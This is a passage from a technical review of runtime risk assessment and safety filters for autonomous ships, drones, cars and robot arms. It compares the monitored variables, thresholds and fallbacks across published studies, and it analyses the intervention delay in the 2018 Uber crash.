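The choice affects how the designer must build the model. Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, point out that a highly autonomous system needs a risk output that its controller can use directly. A human operator can interpret a rating of "medium", but an optimiser needs a number for each option. *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) gives a method for turning a qualitative risk analysis into a numerical optimal control problem, though it still describes human supervisors as necessary.

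### Tests on ships and under ice

Johansen and Utne (2022), in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, put the weighing rule into a controller that considers both risk and operating cost. It can change the ship's active machinery system, control mode and target speed, while a lower-level controller still does the steering. In a case study along a route with changing conditions, the supervisory controller picked the best combination of the three according to its own risk model and costs, and kept the ship under safe control. This shows that the decision rule works as intended, but not whether the risk estimates are right.

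In a follow-up, *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023) added electronic navigational charts to the control system and checked it against formal safety and performance requirements. On two coastal routes, its speed and manoeuvring were similar to those recorded on an existing manned ship. This is useful evidence against the worry that a risk-aware ship would travel too slowly or refuse to leave port. Accidents are too rare to compare on two routes, so the study provides little evidence about them.

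Bremnes, Thieme and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs*, cap the predicted risk for an autonomous underwater vehicle that maps sea ice from below, where its navigation sensors work less well than in open water. The vehicle follows the contour of the ice by adjusting its pitch, using sonar measurements of its motion relative to the surface. A Bayesian network estimates the current risk. They extend it to a decision network by adding the vehicle's options and their value to the mission. The vehicle then chooses the behaviour with the highest mission value among those whose predicted risk is within the cap. A vehicle that was losing track of the ice could, for instance, give up some map quality for more clearance. They demonstrated the method in simulation, so its performance under real ice is still unknown.

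### A bow-tie model of a learned driver

The ship and the underwater vehicle have conventional controllers, but *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a simulated car that a neural network steers using camera images. Its risk model is a bow-tie diagram, with threats on the left, a single loss-of-control event in the middle and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the paths between them can stop a threat from becoming an accident.

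For the car, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in its path. The central event is an approach to one of them at an unsafe speed, and the consequence is a collision. The learned driver is the barrier on the left, because it should slow down in time. An automatic emergency brake is the barrier on the right. It uses radar and overrides the driver when the stopping distance exceeds the distance to the obstacle, so it is a simple safety filter. If r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the two threats occur, p is the probability that the learned driver copes and q the probability that the brake does, then

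collision rate = (r₁ + r₂) (1 − p) (1 − q).

Suppose the car meets 1.5 threats a minute, the driver handles 90% of them, and the brake handles 80% of the rest. The collision rate is 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03 a minute. If a blurred camera lowers the driver's success rate to 60% and heavy rain lowers the brake's to 50%, the collision rate rises tenfold to 0.3 a minute, which means a 26% chance of at least one collision in the next minute.

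The probabilities p and q therefore have to change with the conditions. Hartsell and colleagues estimated them by simulation. To measure the driver's response to other vehicles, they ran 300 scenes in which those vehicles were the only threat and counted how often the car still approached at an unsafe speed. The estimate of p depends on seven readings. Six come from a blur detector and a blockage detector on each of three cameras. The seventh measures how much the current image differs from the training images, which provides a warning that the learned driver does not give.

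In 608 simulated test runs with varied weather, glare and camera faults, the car averaged 0.83 collisions a minute. The estimated rates fitted the observed collisions clearly better than a constant rate did, even though the constant was set to the true average of those runs, which no designer could know in advance. Above about one collision a minute, the estimates were too high.

The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently once the conditions are known. Rain doesn't violate this assumption because it is one of the conditions, but a shared cause that the model omits would. If the driver fails on 10% of threats and the brake on 20%, both fail on 2% if the failures are independent, but on 10% if the brake fails whenever the driver does. The probabilities were also easy to estimate because collisions were frequent. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that in a more refined system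 accidents come from rare combinations of conditions, which random sampling seldom produces.

In a smaller demonstration, an underwater vehicle followed a pipeline while avoiding obstacles. When one thruster fell to 60% efficiency, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then dropped to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed work among its thrusters. A separate fault detector triggered the redistribution. Hartsell and colleagues leave to future work the use of the risk estimate itself to switch controllers or start a contingency plan, which is the step that matters most here.

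### Adjusting safety margins to the situation

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, use a risk model to adjust a machine's safety rules. Their framework, SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment), is a Bayesian network whose inputs include the road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and how road users interact. It returns a risk class for each behaviour of interest in the current situation. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes how a car could use such estimates. A fixed rule for the lateral distance between cars has to suit all conditions, so it can make a car drive more cautiously than necessary. With a risk model, the car could reduce the required distance in benign situations and increase it in riskier ones.

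Schneider and colleagues add that a machine has to assess its own abilities as well as its surroundings. In their example, a baler can control the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it, but the baler's manufacturer cannot know how reliably every make of tractor will respond. In their scheme, each machine carries a conditional certificate, which guarantees a level of safety if the machines it depends on meet stated demands. When a farmer connects the two, the baler checks the tractor's guarantees and can set the maximum speed accordingly. Safety experts write these conditions in advance, so the calculation in the field needs only simple logic.

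Less published evidence supports SINADRA than ReSonAte. Schneider and colleagues mention a proof of concept, a method for learning the networks from data, and an application in logistics, but they report no accident or intervention rates.

### NASA's onboard monitor

NASA has taken the approach closest to automatic intervention on a real aircraft. Ancel, Young and colleagues, in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, describe a monitor for an eight-rotor drone that flies over populated areas on a commercial autopilot. About once a second, a Bayesian network takes in readings from the motors, battery, satellite navigation and radio links, along with the wind speed, and estimates the probability of five events, the worst of which is loss of control. A separate module predicts where the drone would fall and how many people are there, allows for the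 protection of roofs, and returns the probability that the crash would kill or seriously injure someone on the ground. A table then converts the two probabilities into an action:

| Probability of loss of control | Casualty probability below 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | land | land | land | land |
| 10–50% | continue | return or divert | return or divert | land |
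| 1–10% | continue | return or divert | return or divert | return or divert |
| Below 1% | continue | continue | continue | refer to operator or continue |

The other events have fixed responses. A likely loss of navigation calls for landing, for example, and a building closer than the set threshold calls for hovering in place. If several responses compete, landing has the highest priority. Before the system commands a mode, another program checks that the autopilot can enter it.

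The table is easy to inspect, but each cell covers a wide range of probabilities. A drone with a 49% chance of losing control, and a 24% chance of causing a casualty if it does, would continue its flight even though the overall chance of a casualty on the ground is about 12%.

Ancel and colleagues ran 92 bench cases with altered flight logs. The first pass exposed a design error, and all cases passed after they corrected it. On a test flight on 16 March 2022, the drone flew a 1.6 km triangle over a virtual city, with thresholds set to provoke warnings. Early in the flight, the probability of losing control was 10% because of simulated high winds, and the casualty probability was 31%, so the monitor recommended a return. Moments later the probability of losing control was still 10%, but the monitor recommended continuing because a building below would have shielded people from the crash, a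 difference that no single reading from the drone would have shown.

The monitor did not send any of these commands to the autopilot during the flight. From the fourth sampled point onwards, it recommended landing because the estimated battery life had fallen below two minutes, though Ancel and colleagues note that this estimate still needed calibration. The flight is evidence that the software could compute risks and select responses in the air, but not that the responses would have been right or made the flight safer.

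### Where the probabilities come from

Critics object that much of this arithmetic rests on opinion. Utne and colleagues acknowledge that risk analysts typically build Bayesian networks from subjective knowledge, and NASA's experts filled in the probability tables for loss of control and loss of navigation by hand. Live sensor data don't solve this problem, because they update the belief that an engine is worn but not the table that converts wear into a probability of failure. Hartsell and colleagues used simulation instead of opinion, so their results depend on the simulator's accuracy. They list learning from operational data as future work.

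How much an error in the risk estimates matters depends on the decision rule. In the ship example, two engines remain the cheaper choice in the wind even if the true risks are only about a ninth of the estimates. A cap on risk is more sensitive to such errors. The estimated risk with two engines is 0.066%, so if the true risk is twice as high, the ship exceeds its 0.1% limit undetected. Expert probabilities are therefore better for comparing options than for certifying that a risk is below a limit.

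Events missing from the risk model are even harder to handle. Gleirscher notes that a risk model often labels only some states as safe or dangerous. In the approach he adopts, the designer starts with a permissive safe set and removes states from it as analysis shows them to be dangerous, so any hazard the analysis misses stays permitted.

### Slow estimates and fast hazards

An update once a second is too slow for a sudden hazard, because a car at 10 m/s covers its dry stopping distance between two updates. ReSonAte's risk calculation takes only 0.3 ms, but the monitors that feed it raise the time per cycle from 0.024 s to about 0.22 s. The system then smooths its estimate over 20 values, which span more than four seconds at that rate. This is fast enough for slower changes. In one simulated drive, glare set in at 27 s and the car crashed at 38 s, so a risk manager would have had about ten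 seconds to slow down or stop.

Supporters accept the limitation. Schneider and colleagues keep a simple, conventionally engineered mechanism as a last layer of defence, and safety depends on it even if the outer layers work so well that it hardly ever acts. NASA's design also has such a layer, a separate system on isolated hardware, developed to a stricter software standard than the risk monitor. Five times a second, it checks whether the drone would fall outside its permitted area if it lost power. Operational risk management therefore needs a fast override for sudden hazards, and a person or another system must notice when the override's assumptions no longer hold.

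### The shortage of tests on learned policies

Most of the tested systems supervise conventional controllers, whose typical faults engineers can list, such as a worn engine, a weak battery or a lost radio link. A risk model can account for a learned policy's failures in unfamiliar scenes only if a monitor detects that a scene is unfamiliar and someone has measured how often the policy fails in such scenes. ReSonAte did both, but in simulation, and it did not act on the result.

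Larger claims for the approach are still research aims. Utne has argued in a lecture that machines able to analyse their risks comprehensively would behave intelligently, interact safely in difficult environments and win public trust. Her project to develop such machines runs until December 2029, according to NTNU's *ERC Advanced Grant BREACH*. The project summary in CORDIS's *A human-like perception system for marine applications* states that today's autonomous marine systems make decisions without human-like risk perception.

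## Which variables the limit should be computed from

Every risk limit compares a number with a threshold, and the choice of number can change whether the limit is exceeded. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s on a two-lane road. A lorry 20 m ahead in its lane is moving at 13 m/s, and a van has broken down 40 m ahead in the other lane.

| Obstacle | Distance | Closing speed | Time to collision | Required braking |
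|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 20 m | 2 m/s | 10 s | 0.1 m/s² |
| Van | 40 m | 15 m/s | 2.7 s | 2.8 m/s² |

Time to collision is the distance s divided by the closing speed v. Required braking is the constant deceleration, v²/(2s), that would bring the closing speed to zero just before contact. The lorry is the greater danger by distance, but the van is by far the greater danger by the other two measures. A limit on distance alone could push the car out from behind the lorry and towards the van.

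No single variable suits every machine, but a good one should pass five tests:

- It predicts harm early enough for the machine to respond.
- The machine can measure it in time. Tyre grip matters a great deal, but a car may discover it only by braking.
- The available actions can change it. Rain makes driving more dangerous, but no steering command changes the rain, so a rain sensor cannot show which action is safer.
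- Its errors are independent of the policy's. If both rely on one camera, glare can blind them together.
- Designers can calibrate it. They can work out from data how often harm follows a given value, and therefore how much danger a threshold will let through.

### Physical margins

Distance does not predict harm in this example because it leaves out speed. Time to collision and required braking include speed, but both are calculated as if the other vehicle will keep its present speed. Suppose the car is 5 m behind the lorry and both are travelling at 25 m/s. The time to collision is infinite and the required braking is zero. If the lorry brakes hard and the car brakes equally hard half a second later, the car needs a gap of 12.5 m to avoid a collision but has only 5 m. A designer can cover this case by adding a margin for sudden braking by the vehicle in front.

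Physical margins otherwise do well on the tests. Radar measures distance and closing speed many times a second without relying on the policy's camera, braking changes both, and engineers can calibrate the threshold with brake tests. But someone has to describe the hazard in terms of distances and speeds, and the best description is not always obvious.

### A battery with two terminals

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much the exact description of the hazard matters in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*. In their simulation, an OpenVLA policy carries an object past a charged battery with two exposed terminals, 50 mm apart in the main test. A metal object would short-circuit the battery if it bridged both terminals, but not if it approached only one. A hazard was recorded whenever the object came within 20 mm of both terminals.

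The natural variable is the distance to the farther terminal, which is small only when the object is near both. The conventional alternative is the distance to the nearer terminal, which keeps the object away from each terminal separately. With a 5 mm margin, the farther-terminal rule left a hazard in 31.2% of runs and the nearer-terminal rule in 8.0%, but the same margin is stricter under the nearer-terminal rule. When the margin was 20 mm for the farther-terminal rule and 10 mm for the nearer-terminal rule, both left a hazard in 1.6% of runs, with almost the same task success. Combining the rules did no better. On these layouts, an object on its way to both terminals comes close to one of them first, so a suitable margin on either distance stops it.

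Limits based on cruder descriptions performed worse. On another set of layouts, a forbidden box over the gap between the terminals allowed a success rate of 37.0%, compared with 60.4% for the farther-terminal rule at a similar hazard rate. A monitor that reacted only to contact intervened on 9.7% of actions but left the hazard rate unchanged, because two thirds of the hazards involved no contact with anything.

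The choice of fallback had a much larger effect than the choice between the two distances. Each setting had 192 runs:

| Response to a refused action | Farther terminal: success | Hazard | Nearer terminal: success | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | 44.8% | 26.9% |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 4.7% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Smallest correction (barrier rule) | 46.9% | 14.1% | 45.3% | 15.6% |
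| Closest safe option from a list | 50.0% | 21.9% | 51.6% | 35.9% |

The filter refused about a fifth of all actions when the fallback was to hold still, compared with 2% when it was to retreat, which suggests that the arm was getting stuck when it held still. The two methods that stayed close to the policy's action kept the object near the edge of the forbidden region, and Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining hazards to this. Retreat was also the only fallback that reduced hazards for a second policy carrying a bowl.

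Measurement errors matter most when they shift every distance in the same direction. Errors in the terminals' positions with a standard deviation of 20 mm raised the hazard rate of the nearer-terminal rule from 1.6% to 9.4%. Errors of only 10 mm in the size of the carried object raised it to 12.0%, because an object larger than the size used by the filter is closer to both terminals at once. The filter otherwise received exact positions from the simulator, and the study did not model the electricity, so its results are more about geometry than real batteries.

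### Reachability values

A reachability value accounts for the machine's best response, so it reflects both the future harm and how well the available actions can prevent it. For the car with 5 m/s² of braking, the value is the stopping margin, which is 19.6 m for the lorry, if the lorry keeps its speed, and 17.5 m for the van, so the car can avoid both. Once a computer has calculated the values on a grid, looking one up is fast.

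The value is only as independent of the policy as the state estimate used to compute it. If the policy's own camera network supplies the distance to the van, one mistake can cause errors in both the policy and the monitor. Calibration is also indirect, because the value is in metres rather than a probability of harm. The method still needs a formula for failure, and nobody has one for a spilled drink.

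### Learned representations for spills and falls

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replace the formula with examples. They train a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action would change it. A second network learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then estimates the reachability value. The latent safety filter applies a learned safety policy whenever the value of the predicted next state is at or below a threshold.

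The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The image-based monitor misclassified 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a learned monitor that received the car's true position and heading. Its safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 difficult starting points, compared with 246 for the other monitor's policy. But when the world model's training data contained no right turns, the image-based monitor rejected every state from which the only escape was to the right.

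In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one 28-step example, the reachability value dropped below zero at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier reacted only at the last step, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share in which a block fell from 36% to 20% and raised success from 64% to 80%.

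Nakamura and colleagues also tried a monitor that estimated the probability of failure, with the same policy, world model and failure classifier. At a threshold of 10%, blocks fell in 28% of runs. At 5%, blocks fell in 22% of runs, but the robot failed to finish in 70% of runs. This is evidence for using the reachability value, although each monitor had its own fallback policy.

A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. For a policy trained on bad examples, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which corresponds to a fall from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15. It did not interfere with a well-trained policy. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to build the world model and the classifier.

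A camera may also not show the dangerous quantity at all. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both an infrared and an ordinary camera, but failed to do so in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone. A simple classifier on the ordinary images was 87% accurate, mostly because safe images were common. Its accuracy was 63% when safe and unsafe images counted equally.

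A world model was then trained to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, and the infrared camera was removed at run time. The robot now lifted the pan in every trial, but at widely varying temperatures and often too early. It had learned which action reduces the danger but still could not measure how close the danger was.

In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera showed a spill only once it had begun. With the camera alone, the model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor in the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials. Kim and colleagues then calibrated both monitors to miss about 12% of spills, and each missed 14% in the test. When the bottle was empty, the camera-only monitor allowed 18% of pours, while the monitor with touch allowed 60%. Calibration can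 therefore reduce misses even with a poor variable, but the monitor then blocks many more safe actions.

Learned representations do worst on independence from the policy. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared representations and data can make several parts of a system fail together. A monitor that is trained on the policy's data and uses its camera may have the same blind spots as the policy, even though it is separate software.

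### Novelty and confidence

A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training. In one example from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a simulated car drove into an obstacle that the model had never seen anyone enter, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. Their filter, UNISafe, therefore treats unfamiliar situations as failures in their own right. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures novelty as

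uncertainty of the combined prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions.

If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the difference is zero, because the world is random but familiar. If each confidently predicts something different, the difference is large. A threshold from familiar data limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for a new one. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, this distinction mattered:

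| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Learned reachability value | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Value and novelty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Value and total uncertainty, including randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Novelty is still only indirectly related to harm. A new tablecloth is unfamiliar but harmless, and an icy road can look familiar. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested the second case with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's novelty score stayed low until the car crashed, because the images looked normal and the networks' predictions agreed. Another filter, ACoFi, checks whether the learned value agrees with its own later estimate, but it also missed the change because both estimates came from the same wrong model.

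One filter measures the model's error directly at each step by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one the filter infers from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a distance around the next prediction, then finds the worst reachability value among all latent states within that distance. When the car was in a slippery zone, the error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

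A filter can also be too cautious. In a simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With errors deliberately added to the world model's timing, UNISafe had the fewest failures but classed so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled. The error-based filter finished the task more often.

Prediction error also has drawbacks. It appears only after the model has made a wrong prediction, so it gives no warning of the first one. The calculation took about 40 ms per step, compared with 17–18 ms for the other filters, but still fitted within the 67 ms cycle of Cao and Bansal's real robot. If the network that processes the images discards an obstacle, the predicted and new latent states can match perfectly even though both omit it.

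The policy's own confidence is an even weaker measure of danger. It comes from the policy, so it shares the policy's errors, and in Godwin's test of OpenVLA it distinguished failures from successes little better than guessing. It may be more useful for deciding how strict a filter should be.

### Severity and the health of the machine

Most of these monitors count every failure equally. In the Skittles test, dropping one sweet counted as a failure, just as losing most of the bag did. Without a filter, the badly trained policy often spilled about 85% of the contents. With the filter, all but one of the remaining failures spilled less than 5%, an improvement that the failure count does not capture.

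Predicted severity would distinguish these cases. It is also useful when a crash is certain, since the car too close to the wall to stop should still brake. Impact speed is easy to predict, and braking reduces it. It is harder to predict what the car will hit and how badly that would hurt someone. The monitor may need the policy's camera to tell a pedestrian from a cardboard box, and serious injuries are usually too rare to calibrate estimates of injury. Severity also has to be combined with a probability, or the controller would avoid terrible accidents that are practically impossible.

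The health of the machine can change whether an action is safe even when the distance, time to collision and required braking stay the same. If worn brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 45 m to stop, and the van is 40 m away. Health cannot rank actions on its own, since a weak brake does not show which way to steer, so it works best as an input to another variable, as in the Bayesian-network models of ships and drones. It does well on independence, because a voltmeter doesn't use the policy's camera, and on calibration, because engineers can test brakes and motors on a bench.

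Sensors also need health checks. On a real robot that had to tip a tomato into a bin, Cao and Bansal delayed the images by ten steps, or two thirds of a second. The novelty score barely changed in the run they examined, and their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters. A time stamp on each image would have measured the delay directly, without any learning.

### Changing only the variable

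Most of the comparisons above change the fallback or the training along with the monitored variable. The battery study shows why this is a problem, since a change of fallback could easily have hidden any difference between the two distances. To settle which variable is best, researchers would have to keep the policy and fallback fixed and compare how many safe actions each monitor rejects when all miss the same share of dangerous ones.

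*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) comes closest to this design. In its simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze with one randomly placed block, and the fallback brakes the ball. The paper compares three latent states for the monitor: the planner's own, a version also trained on safety labels, and a separate one trained only on safety labels.

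Before building any filters, they measured how well each latent state separated safe actions from dangerous ones. They sorted recorded actions into groups with similar latent states and similar pushes on the ball. If a group contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per group has to refuse all ten to block the dangerous one. They call the share of all safe actions that fall in such mixed groups the overlap. It is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse to block every dangerous action in the data. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent state, 94–96% for the version with safety labels and 44–46% for the separate one.

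The filters that Mootz and colleagues ran could make finer distinctions. A small network gave each action a danger score, and the filter refused actions that scored at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, they took one dangerous action from each of 598 recorded runs and used the 11th-lowest score. A new dangerous action then has at most a 2% chance of passing the filter, if it comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

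| Latent state used by the filter | Safe actions refused | Dangers caused by the block that it missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| The planner's, with safety labels | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate, safety labels only | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block. With the separate latent state, 7% of runs ended in a collision.

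The planner's latent state contained almost no information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. The filter on this latent state did not distinguish the scenes in any of 600 pairs that differed only in the block's position, even though the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter still met the overall 2% limit because most dangers came from the walls. A fair comparison therefore has to report misses separately for each kind of hazard.

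Even in this experiment, the results depend partly on how easily a network can learn from a variable, as well as on what the variable contains. The same small network refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the full true state, including the block's position, but 16.1% when it received the separate latent state, although the full state is missing no information. The results also come from one maze and one world model, and the threshold came from random actions rather than those the planner proposes.

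The battery study adds two requirements. Each variable needs its own range of margins, because a shared 5 mm margin made one rule look four times as dangerous as another that was equally good. The policy also has to reach the hazard. With the terminals at bench height, the arm never brought its load within 20 mm of both, so any monitor would have scored perfectly. None of these experiments tests a hand-written physical margin, a learned reachability value and a novelty score on the same policy with the same fallback.

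## When the limit should act

A filter that monitors a good variable still needs a rule for when to act. Some engineers want it to act late and rarely, because waiting allows the sensors to collect more evidence and many apparent dangers go away by themselves. Auto GCAS acts late because its designers ranked non-interference above preventing collisions. Other engineers want the filter to act early and gently. A car at 10 m/s that starts to brake 20 m from a wall needs only 2.5 m/s² to stop in time, while one that waits until 10 m needs its full 5 m/s² and has no room for error.

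### What an intervention has to gain

Both camps can start from the same calculation. Let p be the probability of harm if the policy's action goes ahead, H the cost of that harm, e the chance that an intervention prevents it, and C the cost of the intervention itself. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pH. Intervening costs C and leaves an expected harm of (1 − e)pH. Intervening is therefore better if

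p × H × e > C,

which puts the threshold at p = C/(eH).

Suppose a crash costs 1,000 times as much as a needless stop, and the stop always works. The threshold for stopping is then a 0.1% chance of a crash. If the stop works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.2%. People have to choose the ratio of 1,000 by judging how much harm is acceptable, because sensors can't measure that. The cost of a needless stop, C, should include any danger the stop itself creates. If stopping carries a 0.05% chance that the car behind causes an equally bad crash, C rises by half, and the threshold for a stop that always works becomes 0.15%.

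These quantities change as the car approaches the danger. Suppose the camera shows something on the road 20 m ahead that could be a plastic bag or a child. At 10 m/s, the car can watch it for almost another second and still stop, and by then the images may be clear enough to tell which it is. Acting at once would often mean braking for a bag. But the stop becomes harsher with every metre, so C rises, and once the car is within 10 m, e falls quickly. The rule compares acting now with never acting, so a designer also has to consider whether the car can safely wait.

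An alarm is useful only if an effective intervention is still available and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots that follow written instructions, therefore evaluates each monitor together with the intervention it triggers. Whether a robot can still recover depends on its recovery controller and the time it has left, so an alarm that comes early enough for one robot can come too late for another. The study's tests cover only a choice between continuing and one scripted recovery.

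### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one decision in 10,000 is hazardous. A monitor detects 99% of the hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe decisions. A million decisions would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 99 | 1 |
| No hazard | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 100. A car that makes ten decisions a second would have a false alarm every ten seconds.

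According to the rule above, the car should still stop every time. Each alarm has about a 1% chance of being real, well above the 0.1% threshold, and the 10,098 stops would prevent 99 crashes, which are as bad as 99,000 stops. But the rule wrongly assumes that every stop does the same harm. A car that stops every ten seconds is too slow to be useful, and its owner will switch the filter off. Designers therefore have to count the harm from false alarms over a whole trip.

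One remedy is to act only after two alarms in a row. If errors are independent between decisions, this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and still catches 98% of hazards, so about half of the double alarms are real. In practice the gain is smaller, because glare that causes one false alarm will probably cause another a tenth of a second later.

A monitor also takes time to diagnose a problem, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns that this delay may cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent. Monitors that use a large vision-language model to reason about a scene run only about once a second, while one of the simpler monitors in the survey responds in under 100 ms.

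A monitor can also add up evidence over many steps. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests such a monitor, which checks whether a learned barrier function still holds. An alarm stops the robot arm and locks its brakes. The paper uses an "impatient" alarm setting because missing an exit from the safe set has serious consequences on a robot. No fault-free run raised an alarm. When nothing stopped the arm, 83 of 180 runs with a fault left the safe set. The paper acknowledges that stopping leaves the task unfinished, and that a monitor could in principle raise an alarm on every run. Any claim about prevented failures therefore needs to include a count of completed tasks.

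### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added a one-second delay to the car's software to deal with false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the delay worked.

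Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it verified the hazard and looked for another path, while Uber relied on the operator to take over if necessary. The software did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

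The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) when its radar first detected the woman. The last column below, calculated from the recorded speeds and approximate distances, gives the steady braking that would have stopped the car in time:

| Seconds before impact | State of the system | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects a "vehicle", not in the car's path | 1.8 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Lidar tracks a "vehicle" in the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
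| 2.6 | Lidar detects a "bicycle", predicted to stay still outside the car's path | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the path; the car plans to steer around it | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle" fully in the path; steering around it is no longer possible; suppression begins | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and a gentle slowdown begins | over 40 m/s² |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph | – |

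Most of the available time had passed before the suppression began, because the software tracked the woman for 4.4 seconds without recognising an emergency. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its classification, so it could not predict her path. The suppression then took up one of the remaining 1.2 seconds.

After that second, the car could not avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. This misapplied the intervention rule, because a slower impact does less harm. The e in the rule should represent the share of harm that the intervention avoids, including by making unavoidable crashes less severe.

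The car was about 22 m from the woman when the suppression began. By a rough calculation, braking from that moment within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph, because the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ made the braking build up slowly. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the actual impact's energy. Removing the delay would therefore have helped much more if the braking could also have built up faster.

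The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. She looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, but found that it reduced safety, particularly when the software would not brake to soften a crash.

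After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression in stages, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But Uber had also changed other parts of the software and was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result does not show that the suppression was unnecessary at the time of the crash.

### Responses between nothing and a full stop

Mild braking that began 5.6 seconds before impact would have stopped the Uber car. Emergency braking for every object with an uncertain classification would have been intolerable, but slowing slightly might have been acceptable.

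The intervention rule shows when such a mild response is worthwhile. Suppose a full stop costs 1 and always works, a crash costs 1,000, and easing off costs 0.2 and prevents 60% of crashes. The expected costs are:

| Probability of a crash | No change | Ease off | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 5.00 | 2.20 | 1 |

Easing off has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between about 0.03% and 0.2%. Without this option, the car would do nothing below 0.1% and stop above it. With it, the car should start to respond at a lower probability but stop only at a higher one. A designer can build this by biasing the policy towards cautious actions in the middle range and overriding it above 0.2%.

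Even a gentle response has to move the machine away from danger, but the smallest corrections in the battery-recycling tests often failed to do so. Cao and colleagues also found that a margin chosen for one carried object may need retuning for another.

### Taking control and giving it back

A switching filter needs one rule for taking control and another for returning it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common take-over rule. The designer takes the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the machine safe and shrinks it by the most the state could change in one control cycle. The backup takes over as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set.

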